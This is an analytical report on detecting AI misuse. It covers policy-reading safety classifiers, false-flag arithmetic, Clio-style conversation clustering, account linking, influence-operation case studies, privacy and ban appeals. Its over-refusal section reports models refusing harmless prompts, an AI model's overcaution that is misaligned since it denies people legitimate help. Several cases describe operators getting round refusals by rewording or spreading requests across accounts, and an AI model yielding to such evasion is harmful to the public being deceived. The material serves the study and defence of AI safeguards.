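Iris does not take the text of a policy as input. It learns its rules during training, so changing them requires gathering new examples and retraining it. For systems that handle video and images, this typically takes weeks, according to *Summarize, Judge, Refine* (2026).

The alternative is a classifier that reads the policy each time it checks content. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) announced two open-weight models that take a written policy and a piece of content, reason about them, and return a verdict with an explanation. A review site could write its own rule on fake reviews and revise it the same day without retraining the model. *Case as Judge* (2026) describes another way to avoid retraining, in which the operator updates a library of example cases.

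This flexibility matters most when a rule is unusual. *AdaGuard* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested classifiers on policies that users might write for AI agents. Qwen3Guard, which has fixed categories, caught 26% of the violations in the main test. The paper's own policy-reading model gave the right verdict 89% of the time, though it had been trained on similar examples. In *SafePro* (2026), a test of harmful professional tasks, the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard model detected 50.5% and Qwen3Guard 10.9%.

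Policy-reading classifiers still make many mistakes with long policies. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) describes a test in which a model had to judge each item correctly under several policies at once. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model did so for 46.3% of items, and OpenAI's internal equivalent did so for 52.2%.

*SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) set a harder version of this task. It gave models 1,000 conversations and asked them to list every rule each conversation broke. With about 16 separate rules, GPT-5.5 got the whole list right 54% of the time. When the researchers added exceptions and conditions, its score fell to 35%, and the score of the larger gpt-oss-safeguard model fell from 39% to 2%. Real policies have many exceptions, such as Anthropic's exception for clearly disclosed parody.

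Most providers don't need a complete list of broken rules, because one is enough to justify action. When Zhang and colleagues asked about one rule at a time and supplied only the relevant parts of the policy, the larger gpt-oss-safeguard model's score on rules with exceptions rose from 2% to 42%. But this method requires 30 checks for a policy with 30 rules.

A common error was matching keywords without checking who was speaking or what they meant. GPT-5.5 sometimes judged that the chatbot endorsed a claim when the chatbot had only attributed it to someone else or had denied it. A classifier that makes this error could flag a history lesson that quotes propaganda.

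OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of high-quality examples can still outperform one that reasons from the policy. Reasoning is also slow and takes a lot of computing power, as much as 16% of OpenAI's total in some recent launches. For subjects such as self-harm, the company therefore uses small, fast classifiers to pick out relevant conversations and a reasoning model to examine them. Sometimes the reasoning model runs in the background so that the user doesn't have to wait, but then a bad reply may appear before it can be stopped.

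### Why most flags can be wrong

Even a very accurate classifier will mostly flag innocent conversations if violations are rare enough. Suppose 1 in 1,000 conversations breaks a rule, and a classifier catches 95% of violations and wrongly flags 1% of innocent conversations. Out of a million conversations, it catches 950 of the 1,000 violations and wrongly flags 9,990 of the other 999,000 conversations. Only 950 of its 10,940 flags, or about 9%, are correct.

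In general, if *b* is the base rate (the share of conversations that are violations), *c* the share of violations caught and *f* the share of innocent conversations flagged, then

share of flags that are right = *bc* / (*bc* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

How often a flag is right depends heavily on the base rate. Nearly half the requests in Reflection's test were harmful, so about 93% of Iris's flags were right at the 5% limit. With the same accuracy and a base rate of 1 in 1,000, only 1.5% would be right. Iris would probably do better in practice, because the test's safe items include deliberately difficult ones. Some base rates are much lower still. Anthropic found election violations in about 0.002% of conversations, and at that rate the classifier in the example would be right about once in 500 flags.

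A second check can remove most of the false flags. Suppose another classifier with the same accuracy examines only the 10,940 flagged conversations, and its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. It confirms about 903 of the 950 violations and wrongly confirms about 100 of the 9,990 innocent conversations, so about 90% of the remaining flags are right. If a human reviewer spends a minute on each flag, the work falls from 182 hours to 17. However, the two checks together miss nearly 10% of violations, up from 5% with the first check alone.

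But two classifiers are likely to make some of the same mistakes. A nurse who asks about a fatal overdose, or a novelist who writes a recruiter for a violent cult, uses words that almost any classifier would flag. Developers also draw on many of the same public datasets and use language models to label the examples. *SafePyramid* offers some indirect evidence, because nearly all the models, whichever company made them, did worse as the rules became more complicated. They may not have failed on the same conversations, but the result makes it hard to assume that their errors are fully independent.

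Even modest overlap has a large effect, as the third row of this table shows:

| Checks applied to a million conversations | Violations flagged | Innocent conversations flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One classifier | 950 | 9,990 | 9% |
| Two classifiers with independent errors | 903 | 100 | 90% |
| Two classifiers, where the second repeats a fifth of the first one's false positives | 903 | 1,998 | 31% |

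Overlap has one benefit. If the same violations are easy for both classifiers to recognise, the second will wrongly clear fewer of those the first caught, so the pair will miss less than 10% of violations.

Providers can reduce the overlap by giving the second check different information, such as the model's reply or the earlier conversation. They can also base the severity of their response on how likely a flag is to be right. If 9% of flags are right, blocking every flagged conversation would turn away about ten innocent people for each violator, while adding a helpline number would only annoy them. Some users disguise their requests to get past filters, so a classifier's accuracy on ordinary prompts overstates how well it stops those users.

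### Harmless requests refused

Like a classifier, a model can mistake a harmless prompt for a harmful one and reject it, which researchers call over-refusal. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example of "How to kill a python process", an ordinary computing question that could be misread as being about killing a snake.

An early benchmark, XSTest, contained 250 handwritten safe prompts, and the XSTest paper attributed many refusals to models reacting to individual words. OR-Bench later expanded the idea to 80,000 prompts that seem toxic but are harmless, according to *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026). That 2026 study used prompts about criminal law to test small models that an organisation can run on its own computers. Telling the models that the request had legal authority made them refuse more often, contrary to what the researchers expected. A court clerk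 who explains why a question is legitimate may therefore get less help.

The best text models now rarely refuse harmless prompts in their developers' tests. Claude Fable 5.1 refused none of Anthropic's benign prompts on sensitive subjects without a system prompt, and 0.34% with the Claude app's system prompt. The older Claude Sonnet 5 refused 1.54% in the same app.

The app's system prompt also raised the share of harmful prompts that Fable 5.1 handled harmlessly from 94.7% to 99.5%. That is about 49 fewer bad replies for every 1,000 harmful prompts, and three more refusals for every 1,000 benign ones. If sensitive but benign prompts outnumber harmful ones by more than about 14 to one, the added refusals outnumber the bad replies prevented. The system prompt may still be worthwhile, since refusing a question about nutrition usually does less damage than providing a harmful diet plan.

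Anthropic ran these tests without the separate classifiers it adds in its products, so the results leave out innocent prompts that only a classifier would block. The tests also count refusals, so a vague answer could pass as a success. Low scores on older benchmarks are less informative than they used to be, because developers now train on similar material. Reflection, for instance, used OR-Bench prompts to help train Iris.

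Progress has been slower in newer kinds of model. *AOR-Bench* (2026) tested how often models that accept audio refuse requests that only seem harmful. Qwen3-Omni refused 48.8% and MiMo-V2-Omni 45.4%. Adding a written description of the background lowered the average refusal rate across models. Context can therefore reduce false alarms in one system and increase them in another, so a company has to test its own system.

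### Other languages and dialects

Most of this evidence is about standard English. Reflection tested Iris only in English and doesn't intend it for other languages. OR-Bench's original software for recognising refusals also worked only in English, so the researchers who studied legal prompts had to compile French and German word lists from the models' own replies.

Anthropic tests its models in seven languages, but the overall rates in the system card combine them, which can hide a serious weakness in one language. Without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 responded badly to 5.3% of harmful prompts. If each language had the same number of prompts, the rate could be 5.3% in every language, or 37% in one and zero in the other six. The actual rates are probably much closer to even, but readers can't confirm this from the average.

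When OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, it published separate results for 14 languages, but they come from a general knowledge test. The larger model scored 85% in Spanish and 60% in Yoruba at its highest reasoning setting. OpenAI warns that these scores do not directly measure how well the model classifies content. Still, a model that understands Yoruba less well will probably misread more Yoruba conversations. It could both miss harmful advice and flag harmless slang, so changing the threshold for flagging content would reduce one kind of error but increase the other.

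Classifiers can treat dialects of the same language differently. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) found that classifiers trained on popular collections of tweets were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English offensive as other tweets. The training labels were part of the cause, since annotators labelled fewer of these tweets offensive when told which dialect a tweet was probably in. The figure may not hold for today's much newer classifiers, but the problem could persist wherever the people or models that supply the labels misread a dialect.

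Translating everything into one language first is a partial solution. *Summarize, Judge, Refine* proposes a model that turns posts, images and videos in any language into a written summary, which another model then checks against the policy. This lets a company use one policy model everywhere. But a summary might easily lose the tone that separates a friendly insult from a threat, and the policy model receives only the summary.

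### When the words are innocent

Some illegal material is recognisable from its content alone. A sexual image of a child is illegal whoever asks for it and whatever they plan to do with it. Whether a lawful output is harmful usually depends on facts missing from the text, such as who will read a meal plan or whether a hotel reviewer stayed at the hotel.

This difficulty affects most lawful harms and some unlawful ones, since a fraudulent invoice can look exactly like a real one. Ready-made classifiers reflect this. For example, none of Iris's 14 categories is named for disinformation, fake reviews or academic cheating.

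Social media companies can give a classifier some of the missing facts. The example prompt in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) includes the user's biography, country, follower count and recent posts. An AI provider has less information, though it may know the account's history. It can ask what the text is for, but usually can't check the answer.

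Checking a prompt is easier when its purpose is plain, as Anthropic's election tests show. *An update on our election safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) reports results for 300 harmful requests, such as writing election misinformation, and 300 legitimate ones. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to all 600, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 99.8%. In simulated conversations where a user built up an influence operation step by step, the rates were 94% for Opus and 90% for Sonnet.

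By September, Anthropic had replaced that conversation test with one that included work such as debugging code, sorting posts and editing copy. In one case, Claude helped with the legitimate messages for a social media campaign but sensibly declined to write the posting schedule and invented account histories that would have made the accounts look independent. The simulated users in this test gradually revealed that they meant to deceive people, but a careful operator would have no reason to reveal that.

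Judging a single message also misses harm that develops over a conversation. Without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 responded harmlessly to 99.3% of individual prompts about suicide and self-harm, but Anthropic judged its behaviour appropriate from start to finish in only 60% of longer conversations on the subject, with a margin of error of 14 points. The Claude app's system prompt raised that to 94%. The two tests use different standards, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but the gap is large enough to matter.

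Checking the whole conversation would help with these cases, and many classifiers can already read earlier messages. But it would not help the planning officer who received 500 letters if the sender started a new conversation for each one. A threshold low enough to flag a letter about turbine noise from an invented teacher would also flag the same complaint from every real teacher.

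## Finding misuse spread across many conversations and accounts

If one account requests all 500 letters in an afternoon, a simple count of similar prompts will expose it. A more careful sender could open 50 accounts and request ten letters through each. No account would then stand out, so the provider would have to notice that 50 apparently unrelated customers all want objections to the same wind farm.

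Operators can also split a campaign into different kinds of task, such as translating text in one conversation, designing a logo in another and fixing a website's code in a third. Honest customers make the same requests. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) calls this the "gray zone" and places a meaningful share of threat activity there. The evidence of misuse may be in another conversation, in another account or on somebody else's website.

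### How Clio groups conversations

Anthropic built Clio to study how people use Claude without having staff read their conversations. In *Clio*, Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) compare the tool to Google Trends, which shows what the public searches for but not who searched. A classifier looks for violations that someone has already defined, whereas Clio sorts conversations by subject, so an analyst can notice a kind of misuse nobody had thought of. It would handle the letters from 50 accounts as follows.

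1. Software records basic facts about each conversation, such as the number of messages. A model adds short descriptions, for instance of what the user asked for.
2. The model leaves out personal details as it writes. A request for a letter from a named teacher at a particular address becomes "write a resident's letter opposing a wind farm".
3. Another model converts each description into an embedding, a long list of numbers. Descriptions with similar meanings get similar numbers.
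4. A method known as k-means sorts the embeddings into clusters. It places a chosen number of centre points among them, assigns each conversation to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats until little changes. The aim is to make the sum of ‖*x* − *m*‖² over all conversations as small as possible, where *x* is a conversation's embedding and *m* is the centre of its cluster.
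5. The software discards any cluster with too few conversations or too few accounts.
6. A model reads sample conversations from each remaining cluster and writes a title and summary, again without private details. A further check removes any cluster whose summary still contains some.
7. The software arranges the clusters in a hierarchy, so that an analyst can start at "writing assistance" and work down to "objections to wind farms". The analyst can also colour a map of the clusters by how fast each is growing or how often Claude refused.

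A Clio run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49, whereas a person who spent a minute on each would need nearly 1,700 hours. On a test set of 19,476 invented conversations with known subjects, Clio recovered the right broad category with 94% accuracy, against 5% for random guessing. But this test measured how well Clio recovers the main subjects people discuss, which is easier than finding a rare abuse. Clio might put the wind farm letters in their own cluster or in a much larger one about writing to the council.

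Anthropic used Clio to find and ban a network of automated accounts that were writing search engine spam with the free version of Claude. Analysts also use Clio when they don't know what to expect, such as after a new capability launches or before a major world event.

Clustering conversations also helps check the safety classifiers. If a classifier flags many conversations in a harmless-looking cluster, it is probably flagging harmless conversations because of their subject. If it flags almost none in a worrying cluster, it is probably missing violations.

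Under its privacy rules, Clio discards clusters that come from only a few accounts, so it would not show any of the 500 letters if one person had requested them all from one account. A provider also needs ordinary account records, which would make that person easy to find.

In February 2025 Anthropic described hierarchical summarisation, which it developed to monitor Claude's use of computers. A model summarises each interaction and then summarises the summaries, so a reviewer can see patterns across many small tasks. For example, one request to open a page and click on an advertisement is weak evidence of misuse, but thousands suggest a click farm.

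The same year, Google researchers proposed a different system, Urania. It offers differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that the results would be almost equally likely with or without any one person's conversation. Tamkin and colleagues had found such guarantees hard to apply to Clio's detailed descriptions. Urania builds its summaries from keywords instead, which makes the guarantee possible but loses some detail.

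### Connecting accounts

An investigator would link the 50 accounts by looking for things they have in common. A shared payment card is strong evidence that one person controls several accounts. A shared internet address is much weaker evidence, because thousands of strangers may use the same VPN, a service that hides where a user is connecting from. Timing can strengthen a weak link, for example if all 50 accounts were opened on the same morning and are active during the same hours.

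Repeated prompts can be even more distinctive. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes an operator in Bangladesh who rotated through 29 Claude accounts to produce false news supporting the Awami League, a party out of power. A program named "fake_news_3.py" requested the same batch each time: 15 headlines, three invented stories and 15 image descriptions. The operator generated at least 1,500 headlines and 300 stories, which is at least 100 batches, or an average of three or four per account. A few such batches might not attract attention on one account, but the same unusual request from 29 accounts is hard to explain innocently.

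Repetition is evidence of automation, but many honest businesses automate their work. In Kenya, an operator had Claude write political tweets in batches of exactly 50 and used the same template to advertise shops. An ordinary marketing agency might also order 50 posts at a time. The instruction to make the tweets look like spontaneous comments from the public was stronger evidence of misuse.

An account's history also shows what a user does after a refusal. According to Anthropic, a Turkish technology company used Claude to build a platform that it sold for manipulating elections in Malaysia. When Claude refused a request, the operator negotiated milder wording and kept working towards the same capability. An investigator with the account's history can see that the aim stayed the same, which a filter that checks only the final prompt could miss.

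Software can rank suspicious accounts, but people usually have to work out an operation's purpose. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, leads come from detection tools, enforcement staff, intelligence partners and public sources. Investigators review the activity, identify who is behind it when the evidence allows, and ban the accounts. They then use what they learned to improve detection.

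Outside tips led Anthropic to two of the nine influence operations in the September report. OpenAI told Anthropic about a banned user in Kenya who had returned to its platform, and Anthropic's investigation then found the tweets. All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary group, provided the tip about an operator behind a radio station in the Central African Republic. Social media companies send leads too. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes an investigation into Cambodian fraudsters that began with a lead from WhatsApp.

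These exchanges help because each company sees only part of an operation. An AI company may see someone draft posts that later appear on a social network. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) observes that threat activity seldom stays on one platform and sometimes involves more than one AI model. Companies therefore send each other indicators, such as web domains and account names. Sharing can also spread mistakes, so a company should check a tip before banning anyone.

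### Dark Clark

Some operators reveal themselves through their paperwork. On 8 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had banned the accounts behind a Russian campaign it calls Dark Clark, which it describes in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*. The operators wrote to ChatGPT mainly in Russian, and used VPNs because OpenAI doesn't allow access from Russia.

The operators ran the Social Research Center, which they presented as a research platform on the Indian diaspora in Latin America and India's relations with the region. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that the centre recruited people in Latin America, who seem to have done honest research without knowing they worked for Russians. Much of what the centre published was apparently the recruits' own work, done without AI. The operators appear to have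 controlled the centre through an invented person, "Mia Clark".

The campaign mainly tried to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America, though some of it seemed intended to influence politics in countries such as Argentina and Bolivia. But the operators mostly used ChatGPT to write internal reports to an unknown superior, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). In most cases, OpenAI didn't see them create campaign content with its models.

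People who ask a chatbot to tidy up a progress report are usually doing ordinary office work, but these reports, taken together, described the centre and the deceptions its operators claimed to have carried out. In one, the operators said that in May 2026 they had used a fake email address that appeared to belong to a regional education authority. They also made more obviously suspicious requests and had ChatGPT create fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, some of which circulated online.

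Huo (2026), in *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*, notes that the reports also shed light on campaigns not previously attributed to Russia. OpenAI did not name the organisation responsible, but it found evidence of connections to Politology, which reportedly continues the influence work of the late Yevgeny Prigozhin and his Wagner Group. Anthropic linked the radio operator in the Central African Republic to Politology as well. The two findings support each other to some extent, but both companies draw on public reporting about Wagner's successors, so both findings could contain the same errors.

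Chinese operators had made a similar mistake earlier in the year. CyberScoop describes a single account that regularly had ChatGPT edit reports on "cyber special operations" against critics of China. The user also asked for help with a propaganda campaign against the Japanese prime minister, Sanae Takaichi. ChatGPT refused, but the user returned weeks later with prompts that gave OpenAI evidence that the campaign had gone ahead. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes a group of China-linked accounts whose work reports also revealed how they operated.

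This source of evidence may not last. Operators can read these publications too, and they could edit a progress report with an open-weight model on their own computer, without sending it to OpenAI.

### Measuring how far an operation spread

Dark Clark was the first operation disrupted by OpenAI that the company placed in Category Five. The categories come from the Breakout Scale, which Ben Nimmo published through the Brookings Institution in 2020, before he joined OpenAI. Anthropic also uses the scale.

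| Category | How far the operation has spread |
|---|---|
| One | It stays in one community on one platform |
| Two | It appears on several platforms without breaking out, or reaches several communities on one platform |
| Three | It reaches several communities on several platforms |
| Four | Mainstream media outside social media carry it |
| Five | Celebrities, politicians or other prominent people amplify it |
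| Six | It leads to a policy response or other concrete action, or calls for violence |

Antoniuk reports that at least some of Dark Clark's false claims spread widely enough to prompt fact-checks and official denials. News coverage would normally place an operation in Category Four. The denials involved officials, which may help explain the higher rating, although an official who denies a claim is not endorsing it. The operators also said that news outlets had picked up their stories, but they had good reason to exaggerate to their superiors. The fact-checks and denials are better evidence because they came from outsiders.

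OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes an operation that the company exposed in August 2026. An investigation into AI-generated social media posts led to the International Burke Institute, a supposed community of experts in Israel with a "sovereignty index" favourable to Russia. Of 36 articles that OpenAI sampled from the institute's website, 34 were copied from work published elsewhere. Typical posts got few views, but the operation's Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. OpenAI placed the operation at the lower end of Category Three because it showed some signs of reaching genuine audiences.

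Anthropic also rated the Bangladeshi operation Category Three. The operation's videos appeared on channels across several platforms, but Anthropic found no evidence that they had reached an audience beyond those accounts. That sounds more like Category Two by OpenAI's standard, so ratings from different companies are only roughly comparable.

The scale also measures how far a message spreads, not how many people believe it. A rumour that officials immediately discredit could score higher than a lie that thousands of people in one community accept. DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, accepts that generative AI can make foreign influence campaigns larger and better, but says whether these campaigns influence public opinion is still an open question.

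### Seventy newspapers, one account

In a case from Anthropic's September report, investigators traced about 70 news websites to a single Claude account. Someone registered the domains from France within ten weeks in mid-2025. Each site looked like an independent local newspaper, with invented reporters and a matching X account. More than 250 other X accounts, many with AI-generated profile photos, helped spread the articles.

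The operator used Claude to write new articles and to rewrite real ones. In every prompt, the operator required the same computer-readable format, exact lengths and three or four links to other articles. Sometimes the operator had Claude rewrite one story with opposite political slants for different audiences. An honest publisher could use much the same format, and slanting a story politically is generally lawful, but this operator deceived readers by concealing that one operator ran all 70 newspapers.

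The sites shared hosting and a single software deployment, which tied them to the account. On 11 September 2025, they also published nearly identical articles about the conflict between the Democratic Republic of Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other.

Anthropic traced the network to LKM Company, a French digital advertising agency. The sites supported different political sides, so Anthropic concluded that the operation was a commercial service that changed its political positions to suit its customers. It found signs that one or more customers had a stake in the Congolese conflict, but could not confirm who they were and found no evidence that a government was directing the work.

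Anthropic banned the account and the organisation, built new detection methods based on how the operation worked, and shared the identifiers it had found with other companies. The network had published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, but few real people seem to have responded to them, and Anthropic rated the operation Category Two.

Anthropic says it stopped the network early, before it could build a real audience. But the nearly identical articles appeared in September 2025, and the report covers activity that Anthropic disrupted from December onwards, so the network seems to have kept operating for at least eleven weeks after the articles appeared. Its small readership may be due more to a lack of public interest than to Anthropic's speed.

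### Profiling people by the batch

A surveillance operation can use an AI model mainly to read people's posts. In June 2026, Anthropic banned an account that was building a platform to profile social media users in Iran and the Persian Gulf. The operator gave Claude about 25 posts at a time and asked for each author's location, demographic group and political leanings, and how confident it was in each answer. The platform sorted people into six groups, including clerical, military and diaspora, and labelled members of the diaspora as supporters or opponents of the government.

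A market researcher might also want to know where people live and what they think, but the rest of the account's activity made the purpose clearer. Claude helped produce briefings in formal Arabic that resembled government reports and recommended messages to counter public opinion. The operator was also preparing more than 255 fake accounts, some to pose as supporters of the Iranian government and others as opponents.

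Anthropic concluded that the work was done by or for S2T Unlocking Cyberspace, apparently an Israeli-Singaporean company that sells intelligence tools. In 2023, the journalism network Forbidden Stories had described an S2T brochure from the Colombian military's leaked files. The brochure advertised fake accounts that could infiltrate private WhatsApp and Telegram groups, collect member lists and eventually help break into members' devices.

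The activity Anthropic saw closely resembled the early stages of that service, and Anthropic found no evidence that anyone had used the later stages on real targets. Other companies may sell similar tools, so the resemblance alone is weak evidence that S2T was responsible. Anthropic may have stronger evidence in the account's records, which outsiders can't examine. Anthropic banned the account, began work on new safeguards and shared its findings with groups that track commercial surveillance.

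### What the published cases leave out

These cases show that particular kinds of misuse occur, but not how common they are. Anthropic says its cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose the most notable and novel ones. A company also has reasons to prefer cases it handled well, and it may withhold others to protect an investigation or its methods.

Anthropic's choice of targets could also be selective. None of the nine influence operations originated in the United States, where the company is based. That could reflect where such operations come from, where Anthropic looks or what it decides to publish. But it didn't limit itself to America's adversaries, linking one operation to officials in the United Arab Emirates, an American partner, and another to an exiled Iranian opposition movement.

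It is even harder to learn what the companies missed. Anthropic reports that most of the influence content it discovered drew little or no genuine engagement, but operations that evade detection may perform differently. The radio operation in the Central African Republic had a real audience because it could use an established station.

An independent auditor could estimate how many abusive accounts have been missed by having two teams search the same records separately. Suppose one team finds 40 abusive accounts, the other finds 30, and ten are on both lists. The second team found a quarter of the first team's accounts, so it probably found about a quarter of all the abusive accounts, which puts the total at about 120. Together the teams found 60 different accounts, which leaves about 60 that both missed. The estimate will be too low if the teams share leads or if some accounts are much better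 hidden than others. Comparing the published findings of OpenAI and Anthropic would not work, because they exchange tips and search different records.

Outsiders can check some of the evidence for who was responsible. Anyone can visit a fake news site, look up when its owner registered the domain, or compare an article with the original. They can't check whether a particular Claude account was used to write the article, because only Anthropic has those records. Independent investigators sometimes confirm part of an attribution, as All Eyes on Wagner did by identifying people in the radio operation.

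The companies express some uncertainty. Anthropic has high confidence in the link it drew to officials in the Emirates, but only low confidence that a contractor for Chinese state security ran an operation to recruit Uyghurs in Syria. In the Burke Institute case, OpenAI said that a handful of real people in Israel may have represented the institute, but that it could not determine how they were connected to the operators in Russia. These statements are useful, but readers still have to trust each company's judgement of its own evidence.

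More regular reporting by AI companies would give researchers and journalists leads and a record of how foreign operations change. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations*, a former head of the US government's Foreign Malign Influence Center argues that AI companies should make such reporting routine, as social media companies have over the past decade. A fixed schedule would also make it harder for a company to publish only when the findings make it look good, though the company would still choose what went into each report.

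### Who can read the conversations

All these methods require a provider to analyse private conversations, nearly all of them innocent. People tell chatbots about their health, their work and their families, and many would write less freely if they expected a stranger to read their messages.

Clio's analysts normally see only summaries. In a test on 5,000 conversations, Clio produced no clusters containing private information. That is encouraging, but the sample was small. If each cluster had at least 50 conversations, there were at most 100 clusters, and finding no private information in 100 clusters is still compatible with a true failure rate of about 3%.

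*CLIOPATRA* (2026) examines how an attacker might extract private information from this kind of summary. Clio's protections include the minimum cluster size and a model that grades each summary's privacy from 1 to 5. Neither offers a formal guarantee. In principle, an attacker could create fake accounts and fill them with conversations similar to the victim's, so that a cluster that would otherwise be too small reaches the minimum size.

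Investigations intrude much further on privacy, because someone eventually has to read what a suspect wrote. For instance, Anthropic quotes the Bangladeshi operator's internal remark that "no one knows the news is fake". Under Anthropic's 2025 terms, staff could not read conversations by default, but its safety team could read them to enforce the usage policy. OpenAI's terms that year allowed authorised employees and outside contractors to review conversations for abuse. Few people would object to someone reading the fake news operator's prompts, but a false alarm can lead reviewers to read the conversations of a novelist or a frightened teenager.

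Misuse monitoring works better when companies keep records for longer. In 2025, Anthropic could keep for up to two years any conversations its classifiers had flagged, and could keep the classifiers' scores for up to seven. When other software used OpenAI's models through its API, OpenAI normally kept the records for up to 30 days to check for abuse. If an investigator noticed the 70 news sites eleven weeks after the suspicious articles appeared, a 30-day log would no longer contain the prompts used to generate them. But stored conversations can leak, and courts can demand them. For several months in 2025, a court order in a copyright case required OpenAI to preserve chats that users had deleted.

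Business customers can keep more of their data out of these systems. The results Tamkin and colleagues published exclude all of Anthropic's business customers, including everyone who uses Claude through its API. When Anthropic announced Clio, it said it also analysed some API traffic for safety investigations, but excluded trusted organisations with zero-retention agreements, under which it doesn't store their conversations. OpenAI offers similar agreements to customers it approves.

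A hospital or a law firm has good reason to want such an agreement, since its conversations contain other people's secrets. But if the website that writes letters to the council had one, the developer could screen each letter as the model wrote it but could not later compare all 500. Only the website's owner would still have the records needed to notice the pattern.

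## Penalties, appeals and the limits of enforcement

Once a developer has linked 50 accounts to one batch of wind farm letters, it can warn the account holders, limit their use, suspend them, close their accounts or, very rarely, tell the police. Many of the people it penalises will have broken no law, and the developer both writes the rules and decides who has broken them.

### From a warning to a ban

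An OpenAI help page, current in November 2026, describes warnings, temporary suspensions and permanent closures. ChatGPT can also end a conversation over concerns about violence, and OpenAI sometimes contacts the police.

| Response | Effect on the user | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Keeps access, but risks more if the problem continues | Software flags the activity, and staff may review it |
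| Ended conversation | Cannot continue that chat | Software |
| Temporary suspension | Loses access for a limited time | Software flags the activity, and staff may review it |
| Account closure | Loses the account, and possibly any others they hold | Trained reviewers, at least where violence is the concern |
| Police referral | May hear from the police | Investigators, with advice from mental health experts in difficult cases |

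OpenAI may penalize a user without a prior warning. It considers how serious the violation is, whether the user has broken the rules before and what the law requires, according to its *Transparency & content moderation* (2026). *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), an OpenAI post about violence, says trained staff read flagged conversations in context because software can miss what a user meant. OpenAI says only that staff "may review" other violations, so software may impose some penalties alone.

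OpenAI users can appeal a penalty through a link in the email that notifies them of it. The appeal goes back to OpenAI, which says it will reverse the penalty if it agrees that it made a mistake.

Business customers often get more of a chance to respond. Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models through its cloud service, and its *Abuse monitoring* explained in 2025 that the company emails a customer once it has confirmed abuse. Unless the abuse is severe or keeps recurring, the customer can usually explain or fix it before losing access. The website that writes letters to the council might therefore get time to check that the residents using it are real. That is reasonable, because closing the website's account would also cut off every honest resident who uses it.

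### Acting on suspicion

Anthropic used to penalize users only when "we learn that you have violated our Usage Policy". Since 12 November 2026, it has needed only to "suspect that you may have" done so. Rijo notes that the company also added two milder penalties, a warning and a limit on use, to its existing options of slowing, suspending or ending someone's access.

Suspicion is a sensible standard for a mild penalty. Suppose a penalty does an innocent user harm *C* and prevents harm *H* when the user really is breaking the rules. If *p* is the probability that the user is guilty, the penalty does more good than harm only when

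*p* > *C* / (*C* + *H*).

A wrongful warning might cause the user 1 unit of annoyance, while a deserved one prevents 9 units of harm. The company should then warn users who are more than 10% likely to be guilty. If a wrongful ban causes 40 units of harm and a deserved one prevents 10, the company should be more than 80% sure before banning anyone. Flags from a single classifier that are right 9% of the time would justify neither penalty, while flags shared by two independent classifiers that are right 90% of the time would justify both.

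Anthropic's new wording doesn't make this distinction, so the company can close an account on the same suspicion that would justify a warning. The practical effect may be small, since Anthropic could seldom be certain of a user's guilt under the old wording either. But an innocent customer who loses access will find it harder to argue that Anthropic broke its own terms.

### Eleven million bans

Anthropic (2025) reported 1.1 million bans for the second half of 2024 and has since published a new count every six months. The last two columns are calculated from its rounded figures.

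| Period | Bans | Appeals | Reversals | Share of appeals that succeeded | Reversals as a share of bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% | 0.14% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% | 0.14% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% | 0.37% |

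Anthropic (2026) gives no reason for the jump to 11.4 million. The new wording on suspicion took effect more than four months after the period ended, so it can't explain the jump. Anthropic's crackdown in August and September 2026 can't explain it either.

A broader definition is also an unlikely explanation. In August 2025 Anthropic described the figures as bans for breaking its Usage Policy. By January 2026 its description also included breaches of its terms of service and supported-countries list (Anthropic, 2026). If that changed what the company counted, it should already have affected the figure for late 2025, which was only 1.45 million.

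Growth probably accounts for part of the jump in bans. Anthropic's revenue rose about eightfold, from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026). Bans rose by about the same factor. But revenue is a poor guide to the number of accounts, since one large company can spend millions while a spammer with 1,000 free accounts pays nothing.

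Better detection of automatically created accounts could also have raised the total. But if those accounts made up nearly all the extra bans, the share of bans appealed would probably have fallen, because a spammer can open another account instead. The share hardly changed, from 3.6% to 3.5%.

Reversals rose about 25-fold, much faster than bans. Anthropic may have banned a larger proportion of innocent people in early 2026 or judged appeals more generously, and the totals are consistent with both explanations.

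### Why the reversal rate is not an error rate

In late 2025, 3.3% of appeals against Anthropic's bans succeeded. The people who appealed may differ greatly from the banned users who didn't. Some innocent users never see the email or find it easier to switch to another chatbot, while some guilty ones appeal because they lose nothing by trying. Anthropic's reviewers can also wrongly grant or reject appeals.

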